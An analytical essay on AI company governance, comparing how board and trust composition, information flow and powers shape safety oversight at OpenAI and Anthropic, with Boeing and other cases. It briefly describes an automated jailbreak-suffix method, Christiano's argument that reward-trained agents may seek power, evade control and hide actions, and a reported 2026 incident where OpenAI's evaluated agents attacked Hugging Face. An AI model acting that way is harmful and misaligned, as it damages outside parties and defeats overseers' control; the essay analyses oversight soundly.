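Estimates of how many large companies have a director who knows about AI vary almost threefold. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting one or more of their directors with AI experience rose from 11 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) gives 13 per cent for the same index. Henderson and Smith put the share of individual directors with AI experience at 5 per cent, while The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* puts it below 3 per cent.

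The estimates differ partly because there is no agreed definition of AI expertise. Companies write their directors' biographies, and the AI experience they cite ranges from running a business with AI projects to holding a certificate in AI ethics, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Boards Increasingly Tout AI Expertise* (2025). Companies also have a reason to add AI to old biographies, because investors now ask about it. Some of the increase in reported expertise since 2022 may therefore not reflect new knowledge.

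In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a report from the index provider MSCI, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood used AI to read the biographies of 14,528 directors at 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries. They classed 286 directors, or 2 per cent, as AI experts. The share of boards with at least one AI expert rose from 15 per cent in December 2021 to 25 per cent in June 2025.

To count as able to influence the board, an expert also had to be independent, sit on fewer than four boards, hold a committee seat or other significant role, and either own at least $150,000 of the company's shares or be subject to a policy requiring share ownership. Only 14 per cent of boards had an expert who met every condition. Experts most often failed because they lacked a significant role, which suggests that many companies recruit specialists and then leave them off the committees where they could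 be useful.

The share requirement makes sense for investors, whose interests it is meant to protect, but it may work against safety. The bank research suggests that experts who share the shareholders' interests can favour too much risk, and Anthropic bars its trustees from owning its shares for much the same reason. A version of this test for AI safety would drop the share requirement or replace it with evidence that the director cares about harm to outsiders.

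Research on directors' AI knowledge has mostly measured financial performance. Axios cites an MIT study in which companies with AI-literate directors had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. A few directors are unlikely to account for a gap that large, and companies that already do well from technology probably find it easier to recruit people who understand it. *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity, and Firm Idiosyncratic Risk* (Hudson and Morgan, 2026) does study risk, but defines it as the part of a company's share price movements that is specific to that company.

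The result most closely related to safety is about misconduct. Tufford and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hasija and colleagues, who found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director combined expertise, independence, motivation and enough time for the job. That supports the idea that expertise helps only when combined with other qualities, but the expertise studied was not in AI. None of this research tests whether directors who understand AI prevent accidents, delay dangerous releases or respond faster to warnings.

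### What Kolter and Christiano know

The two specialists on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have studied different ways in which AI systems fail. Zico Kolter, its chair, studies robustness, which is whether a system still behaves properly when someone is trying to break it. In 2023 he and several colleagues published an automated method for finding strings of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, made chatbots answer it. They developed the strings on openly available models and found that many also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT. If testers report that a model refused 98 per cent of forbidden requests, a chair with that background will probably ask what attacks they used.

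Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his government work included looking for model capabilities that affect national security. He therefore knows how developers train these models and how an outsider tests them.

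When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model. He also wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

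Christiano argues that companies may soon automate AI research completely, and that the resulting systems could then improve their successors so fast that six months would bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. He also argues that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, evade control and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show this risk is more than theoretical. Faster progress would make the problem harder to solve and leave less time to solve it.

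Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. This only partly answers the worry that a respected name could make a company look safer than it is, because few of the many people who hear of the appointment will read the statement.

Christiano's views also count against the idea that familiarity always makes experts complacent, since he has worked on these systems for years and is more alarmed than most directors would be. But plenty of people with similar technical knowledge think the risk is far lower, so a company that says it wants an AI expert could choose one who will worry very little. Christiano also brought a different viewpoint, so his effect on the board can't show what knowledge alone would do.

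### Does Anthropic's trust need an AI safety researcher?

Mowshowitz complains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. This is weak evidence of a decline, because Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the first five trustees. Still, Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had spent a year looking for people with a deep understanding of AI's risks and likely course, whereas its more recent announcements emphasise other things.

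The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has argued for breadth. When Richard Fontaine joined, Shah said in Anthropic's announcement that Fontaine's national security experience would help as powerful AI affected global security. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, Shah said the trust needed people who understood how AI was reshaping economies and the balance of power between countries. Cuéllar had also helped to lead California's working group on advanced AI models, so when he left for a job at Anthropic, the trust lost some knowledge of AI policy as well as law.

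A good argument supports these choices. A model can do great harm without any failure of alignment, for example if a foreign government steals it, and a security expert may see that danger sooner than a machine-learning researcher. The trustees can also get technical advice from outside researchers more easily than they can hire the judgement or public standing of a former central banker.

Ben Bernanke's career shows both the value and the limits of experience in financial oversight. As head of the Federal Reserve, he observed that senior managers at some banks hadn't realised how exposed they were to risky mortgages, a remark that Ellul and Yerramilli quote at the start of their paper. Somebody who has seen that happen should know to ask what Anthropic's managers may be missing. Yet in March 2007 Bernanke, one of the world's leading experts on financial crises, misjudged the start of one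 when he told Congress that the trouble in risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained.

The trust's main task is to choose directors, and breadth helps less with this than it may seem, because people who don't know a field find it hard to tell its best experts from its most confident ones. The trust has not yet chosen an AI researcher as a director. Anthropic presented Vas Narasimhan, who has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, as someone used to bringing new technology to people safely in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant, since drug makers have to prove that a product is safe before selling it. But they have established trials for this, and nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will stay under human control.

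Anthropic's plans strengthen the case for a technical specialist among its trustees. Mowshowitz reads its share prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that the company will fall behind its rivals if the plan fails. Christiano considers this development the most dangerous. Trustees who advise on it would benefit from a colleague who can challenge the company's researchers on technical grounds, and one such person among five would leave four seats for expertise in security, law and economics.

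### When one director knows more than the rest

If a board has only one AI expert, the other directors may stop thinking for themselves. Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, a memo from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, consider whether boards need an AI expert. Morrison (2026), in *Director AI Expertise Considerations & Alternatives*, lists the memo's reasons for caution: few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the qualifications to direct a public company, AI is central to only a small share of businesses, and colleagues may defer too much to the expert. The second reason doesn't apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, since AI is central to their business, but the other two do.

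Whether deferring to an expert is harmful depends on how accurate the expert is. Suppose four directors each judge correctly 70 per cent of the time, a fifth is an expert, and all their errors are independent. If the expert is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 86 per cent of the time, so deferring to her is worse than voting. If she is right 95 per cent of the time, a vote is right only 90 per cent of the time, so deferring is better. The two methods are equally good when her accuracy is about 89 per cent. Nobody knows an expert's accuracy on dangers that have never occurred, so a board can't work out whether it would do better by deferring or voting.

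The same board can also outvote an expert who is right. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, she will be right and still lose the vote in about 7.5 per cent of all decisions. A second specialist makes both problems less likely, because she can support the first when they agree, and any disagreement between them shows the other directors that the question is open. Kolter and Christiano can do this for each other. At Anthropic, the expert to whom the board would defer is the chief executive.

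Experts in a small field also tend to know the people they oversee. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and he was the lead author of a 2017 paper on learning from human feedback that he wrote with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and AI developers are its natural customers. These ties don't show that either man is biased, but directors who have them may hesitate to embarrass former colleagues or future clients. People trained in the same few laboratories may also overlook the same dangers, and the researchers who most distrust AI companies are the least likely to join their boards.

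Experts can also distort oversight by focusing too much on their own field. Veronesi and colleagues describe a study of five English cancer networks, which found that some doctors on the boards mainly promoted the interests of their own specialty. Similarly, an alignment researcher might give loss of control more attention than fraud or discrimination, and a security officer might worry most about foreign spies. This is a reason to want several kinds of expertise on a board, rather than simply as many AI experts as possible.

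### Proposals for who should sit on these boards

Published proposals rarely name an ideal mix of members. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier published a guide to designing an AI ethics board, a body that an AI company sets up to reduce the risks from its systems. They cover five questions about the board, which concern its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. For each question they discuss how the options would affect the board's ability to reduce risk, but they don't recommend a single design. An ethics board can be separate from the board of directors, so a company could use one to bring in people who would never become directors, such as the working artist Margaret Mitchell wanted at OpenAI.

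In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI with eight members, including a mathematician from Gambia, a philosopher, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, a Black woman who led the conservative Heritage Foundation. The members varied in expertise, demographics and opinion. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it. Some of the people the council was supposed to reassure saw her presence as a threat, so the wider range of viewpoints made the council less legitimate to them.

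In a foreword to Tufford and colleagues' report, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests that, instead of appointing a specialist, a company could teach the whole board about AI or have an independent expert report to it regularly. Both would reduce the board's dependence on one director. At an AI developer, they would probably work better alongside a specialist director than in place of one, because a course can't prepare a banker to question a research team and an outside expert can't vote on board decisions.

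The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers a more specific model. It requires the risk committee of a large bank to include at least one person with experience managing risk at large, complex firms. Knowledge of finance alone is not enough, which fits what the two bank studies found. An AI developer could similarly reserve one committee seat for someone who has run safety in a dangerous industry, such as aviation or nuclear power, and another for an AI safety researcher from outside the company.

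Reserving seats for experts could make boards less demographically diverse, because most senior AI researchers are men. This matters on a board of seven, where two reserved seats take up more than a quarter of the places. The conflict is smaller if the company looks beyond the people its directors already know. In 2016 the finance researchers Daehyun Kim and Laura Starks reported that women directors at American companies often brought skills that their boards had lacked. A wide search for missing knowledge may therefore bring in more women too, as Firth-Butterfield's advice implied. Searching by sex first would not ensure that the board gains that knowledge.

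## Can a board's composition matter if the board lacks power or information?

A board can stop a dangerous product only if it learns of the danger, decides correctly and has its decision carried out. Most arguments about who should be a director concern the decision. Suppose a better mix of directors raises the chance of a correct decision from 60 to 80 per cent. If the board learns of 90 per cent of dangers and 90 per cent of its decisions are carried out, its chance of stopping a given danger rises by 16 percentage points, from 49 to 65 per cent. If it learns of only 20 per cent of dangers and half its decisions are carried out, the chance rises by two points, from 6 to 8 per cent.

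The calculation treats information and power as fixed, but directors can affect both. Some directors hear warnings that others never would, and some are better at keeping a decision from being reversed. OpenAI's 2023 board is the hardest case for the view that composition matters, because it had many of the qualities that critics wanted in its successors and still failed to make its most important decision last.

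### Why the dismissal of Altman failed

Of the six directors on OpenAI's board, two were women, three came from outside the company, and two had expertise in AI or security. Yet Altman returned within days after the board dismissed him.

On one reading, the composition of OpenAI's board made it willing to act but didn't give it enough power to succeed. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The directors could legally have refused to take Altman back, but the company would then have had almost no employees. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

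Independence explains the directors' votes better than sex does. All three outside directors, two women and a man, voted to dismiss Altman. Ilya Sutskever was the only one of the three insiders who did, and he changed his mind within days. With all six directors at a meeting, three votes would not have been enough to dismiss Altman, so both women's votes were needed. Nobody can know whether men in their seats would have voted differently.

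The supermarket chain Market Basket has dismissed Arthur Demoulas twice. In 2014, employees protested, customers stayed away, and after a summer of empty shelves the relatives who opposed Demoulas agreed to sell him their shares. In 2025, the directors first suspended him and had lawyers investigate. They also had the support of his three sisters, who together owned most of the company. A Delaware judge upheld the second dismissal in 2026.

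OpenAI's directors had no such owners behind them, because the investors in the commercial company wanted Altman back. But they could have prepared better. Lawyers who later reviewed the firing found that the board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Directors who had removed a chief executive before might have found a lasting successor and prepared evidence to show the staff. Such experience is also part of a board's composition, and it may affect whether a decision lasts as much as whether the board makes it.

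### Was the dispute about safety?

The other reading is that the dismissal was about trust, and so reveals little about safety oversight. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal between December 2023 and March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in good faith and within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", as the journalists O'Brien and Hadero reported.

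OpenAI published only the summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), so outsiders can't check these findings. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, had also joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. The main finding is still plausible, because the old board's announcement complained about Altman's candour and did not mention a dangerous model, and WilmerHale concluded that the announcement was accurate.

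A board that relies on the chief executive for information can't easily judge safety without also judging whether to trust that executive. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She said she was used to the board not being informed. In a 2024 podcast, she said that chief executive Sam Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

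Two other former directors gave similar evidence. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Tasha McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She worried about the board's oversight at a time when she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

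This testimony calls for caution. Musk's lawyers used it to support his case, which he lost, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT as a research preview based on technology it already sold, so managers may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention. If so, they underestimated what became the most important product in the company's history, which shows why a board shouldn't leave managers to decide what it needs to know.

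The two readings are therefore compatible. The directors probably didn't dismiss Altman over any particular danger, but they had concluded that they couldn't oversee the company, including its safety, while relying on a CEO they didn't believe.

Composition also affected what the outside directors knew. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had written them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, drawing largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. A board without a senior scientist like him might never have received it. Altman is now the only manager on the OpenAI Foundation's board, which makes the board more independent than it was in 2023. But it no longer has the kind of insider who warned the others then, so its outside directors depend more on formal reports.

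### Boeing's directors had experience but no safety reports

Boeing shows how little experienced directors may learn without such reports. When a 737 MAX first crashed, in October 2018, three of the company's 13 directors were women, the number researchers often give for a critical mass. The board also had relevant expertise. Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer.

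In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, the Delaware judge who let most of the shareholders' lawsuit proceed, described what the board had lacked. It had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and none of its committees' charters mentioned the subject. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The directors didn't discuss aircraft safety regularly, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Employees had no way to bring safety concerns to the board, so their complaints stopped with management.

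These gaps also affected how the board responded to the crash. The directors first held a call about it 25 days later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs, and the second aircraft crashed in March.

Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. But the shareholders had obtained Boeing's internal board documents, and if the minutes contain no regular discussion of safety, that is evidence that the board did not regularly discuss it. It is less clear that a committee would have prevented the crashes, because managers who kept a problem from the full board might have kept it from a committee too.

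Boeing's next steps help separate the effect of a board's structure from that of its composition. In April 2019 the board set up a committee, led by Giambastiani, to review how the company designed and developed its aircraft, and later that year it created a permanent safety committee. Giambastiani had already been a director for years and his expertise hadn't changed, but he now had a specific responsibility and reports to read.

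The settlement then addressed both the board's composition and its access to information by requiring Boeing to appoint another director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsman's office where employees could raise concerns. The panel blowout in 2024 showed that these changes hadn't made the company safe. Composition can still matter, though, because a board can create its own committees. Any of the 13 directors could have proposed a safety committee before 2018, and a former safety regulator might have been quicker to notice that there wasn't one.

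### Who can stop a release at OpenAI?

OpenAI now has the kind of committee that Boeing lacked, and it becomes involved near the end of a process that managers and their staff control until then. Staff first test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and compare the results with thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

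The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, confirms that the company's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. If the committee could intervene only when a model missed those thresholds, managers could answer any objection by pointing to a passed test.

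The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. This could be more powerful than the right to halt a release, because the company can't release a model that needs approval until the committee agrees, whereas a committee that can only object must learn of the danger in time. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which actions count as safety and security, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

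The OpenAI Foundation's board can also remove the directors of OpenAI Group, who can dismiss the chief executive. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorney general can enforce these terms in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. A revolt like the one in 2023 could still force out the committee's members, but their successors would have the same powers.

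One weakness is that all nine voting directors of OpenAI Group also sit on the Foundation's 11-member board. If the other two members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, wanted the Foundation to remove an OpenAI Group director over a safety decision, they would need four more votes, all from that director's colleagues. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors in this position would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

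Kolter and Christiano have no vote on OpenAI Group's board. This matters little for stopping a particular release, because the committee has its own authority to do that. The lack of a vote matters more for decisions that create pressure to release models, such as revenue targets and contracts for computing power. By the time a model reaches the committee, the company may have promised it to customers or borrowed money against expected sales.

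As the committee's chair, Kolter must receive everything that OpenAI Group's directors regularly receive and anything else they are told about safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. But if managers tell the directors nothing about a problem, Kolter has no right under this term to hear about it either.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why that gap matters. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by AI agents traced it to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private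 Gain.

It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of these warnings at the time. The models were still in training and testing, so the committee's power to block a release would not have given it a natural occasion to step in. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, but it could have used that authority only if someone had told it what was happening. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

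The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. The Foundation could get staff for the committee, because the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the employees, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A few full-time investigators who reported to Kolter and could read incident logs would probably improve the committee's information more than another expert director would.

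The committee does use its powers. Kolter testified that nobody had resisted its two formal requests to delay a model. This suggests that a board can enforce a limited decision about one model more easily than the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But the requests may have met no resistance because the delays were short and cheap. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long they lasted or what they cost.

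### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who makes decisions at the company, but it has no known power to stop a release itself. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need permission from either.

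Anthropic's board can overrule managers, as any company's board can. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required managers to leave such decisions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Both are trust appointees without a background in AI research.

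According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Anthropic's final prospectus confirms that the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The founders' single special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. The founders therefore can't choose the whole board, and if the trust's four directors agreed, they could outvote the other three.

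If those four directors supported a release that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees could remove them and elect others. But finding four willing and qualified people to direct one of the world's most valuable companies might take months, and Anthropic could release the model in the meantime. The trust's influence on a single decision therefore depends mainly on which directors it chose long before. This makes the composition of the trust more important, because a poor choice of director is hard to correct in time.

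Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Before they appoint a new trustee, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows Anthropic to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The notice gives one of the managers whom the trust is supposed to check a chance to comment on proposed trustees, though not to veto them.

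### Can anyone override Anthropic's trust?

Morley and colleagues, who helped to design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, explained in 2023 that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called this a failsafe for shareholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the same provision to question whether the trust had any real power. The trust's power depends partly on the size of the required majority. It would be fairly secure if a change required 95 per cent of shares, but not if two or three large investors held enough shares to make the change.

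In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. The certificate allowed the trust's special share to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus three weeks later and concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This fits Anthropic's filing, under which employees get a special class of stock with voting rights only on "certain limited matters". Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties. These accounts may all be correct for the documents and dates they describe, but the exact terms remain uncertain.

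If Mowshowitz is right, the listing moved the power to override the trust away from outside investors. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic after the offering, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote. In 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with a founder against the board, and Anthropic's rules may give a similar alliance a formal way to override the trust. Whether this would make the company less safe depends on what its employees want, and some might object to a dangerous release before the trust did.

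The founders' advantage isn't permanent. Lichtenberg explains that their special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. If the founders can't agree how to vote, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The trust could therefore eventually hold the most power at Anthropic, under trustees who haven't been chosen yet.

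### Do mission-minded directors have too much power, or too little?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that directors and trustees who protect a mission answer to nobody. He and Idan Reiter call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

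The decision led to boycotts and lawsuits, and seven American states sold pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Gioino also reports that Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. The dispute can't account for all of that, because Unilever warned investors in the same week as the announcement that rising costs would hurt its profits. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, the opposite of what the independent directors had wanted.

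Fried thinks that OpenAI's directors failed in the same way in 2023. They wanted a safer company, but Altman stayed, the directors who had challenged him left, and leading safety researchers left after them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice. In 2024 the company told her that it was dissolving her team.

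The failed dismissal therefore probably weakened safety oversight at first. Its effect over several years is harder to judge, since the pressure that followed may also have helped produce the committee's present powers. Fried argues that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained now than the old board was. Gioino adds that Altman selected the current board, but this can't be true of every director, because Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and is still on the board.

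In June 2026 Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because he understood that investors could end the trust. He expected the trustees to push the company in their direction but "back off" if investors strongly objected. This may reassure investors, but it is a serious flaw for safety because the release that most needs stopping could be the one investors most want.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. She finds that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". She argues that advanced AI costs so much to develop that every company has to satisfy its funders, whatever its legal form.

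Anthropic's finances show how strong this pressure can be. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Zinner. The company owes this money, roughly $190 million a day, whether or not it releases a model. But it also expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, enough to cover more than a year and a half of payments at that rate. For now, its directors could probably afford to delay a model for several months.

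Lévesque's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that these companies never give up anything for safety. Kolter's committee has delayed models, and in 2026 OpenAI paused some training and evaluation when its Astra model approached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. But short delays are weak evidence against her, because a company can accept them and still put profit first in every large decision. Stronger evidence would be a case in which directors, for safety's sake, gave up a major product or let their company fall well behind a rival, but neither company has publicly documented one.

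Fried and Lévesque disagree less than they seem to, because Fried is mainly describing the law and Lévesque is describing commercial pressure. Nobody could easily remove OpenAI's directors by legal means in 2023, but they gave in to commercial pressure in less than a week. Directors who are legally unaccountable can still give in to people whose departure would ruin the company.

### When composition can make a difference

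A board's composition is most likely to matter when a question reaches the directors before managers have acted, and when a modest decision is enough. Both conditions hold when OpenAI's committee is deciding whether to approve a model. If Kolter doubts the tests, he can ask for more, and if Christiano thinks the model may be hiding something, he can tell the others why. Bankers on the same committee would have the same authority but might not know what to ask. If a director's experience of discrimination or surveillance helps her recognise a harm, she could also raise it at this stage.

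A board's composition matters much less when nobody tells the board about a problem. No mix of directors could have acted on the June warnings at OpenAI without hearing of them. Formal reporting may be especially important for directors from outside the technology industry, whom diversity campaigners often want to appoint. These directors are less likely to have friends at the company who would warn them privately, as Sutskever warned his colleagues in 2023.

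A board's composition also matters less when its only effective response is so drastic that employees or investors will reverse it. Adding another woman or another safety researcher to OpenAI's board in 2023 would probably not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave. A smaller power, such as the power to delay one product, might have let the directors act on their doubts earlier and at less risk to the company.

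A single appointment can change a board's balance of power. While the trust's seat on Anthropic's board is empty, the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee, can break a three-to-three tie. Filling the seat will take away that deciding vote. For that purpose, the new director's independence will matter more than their sex or technical knowledge.
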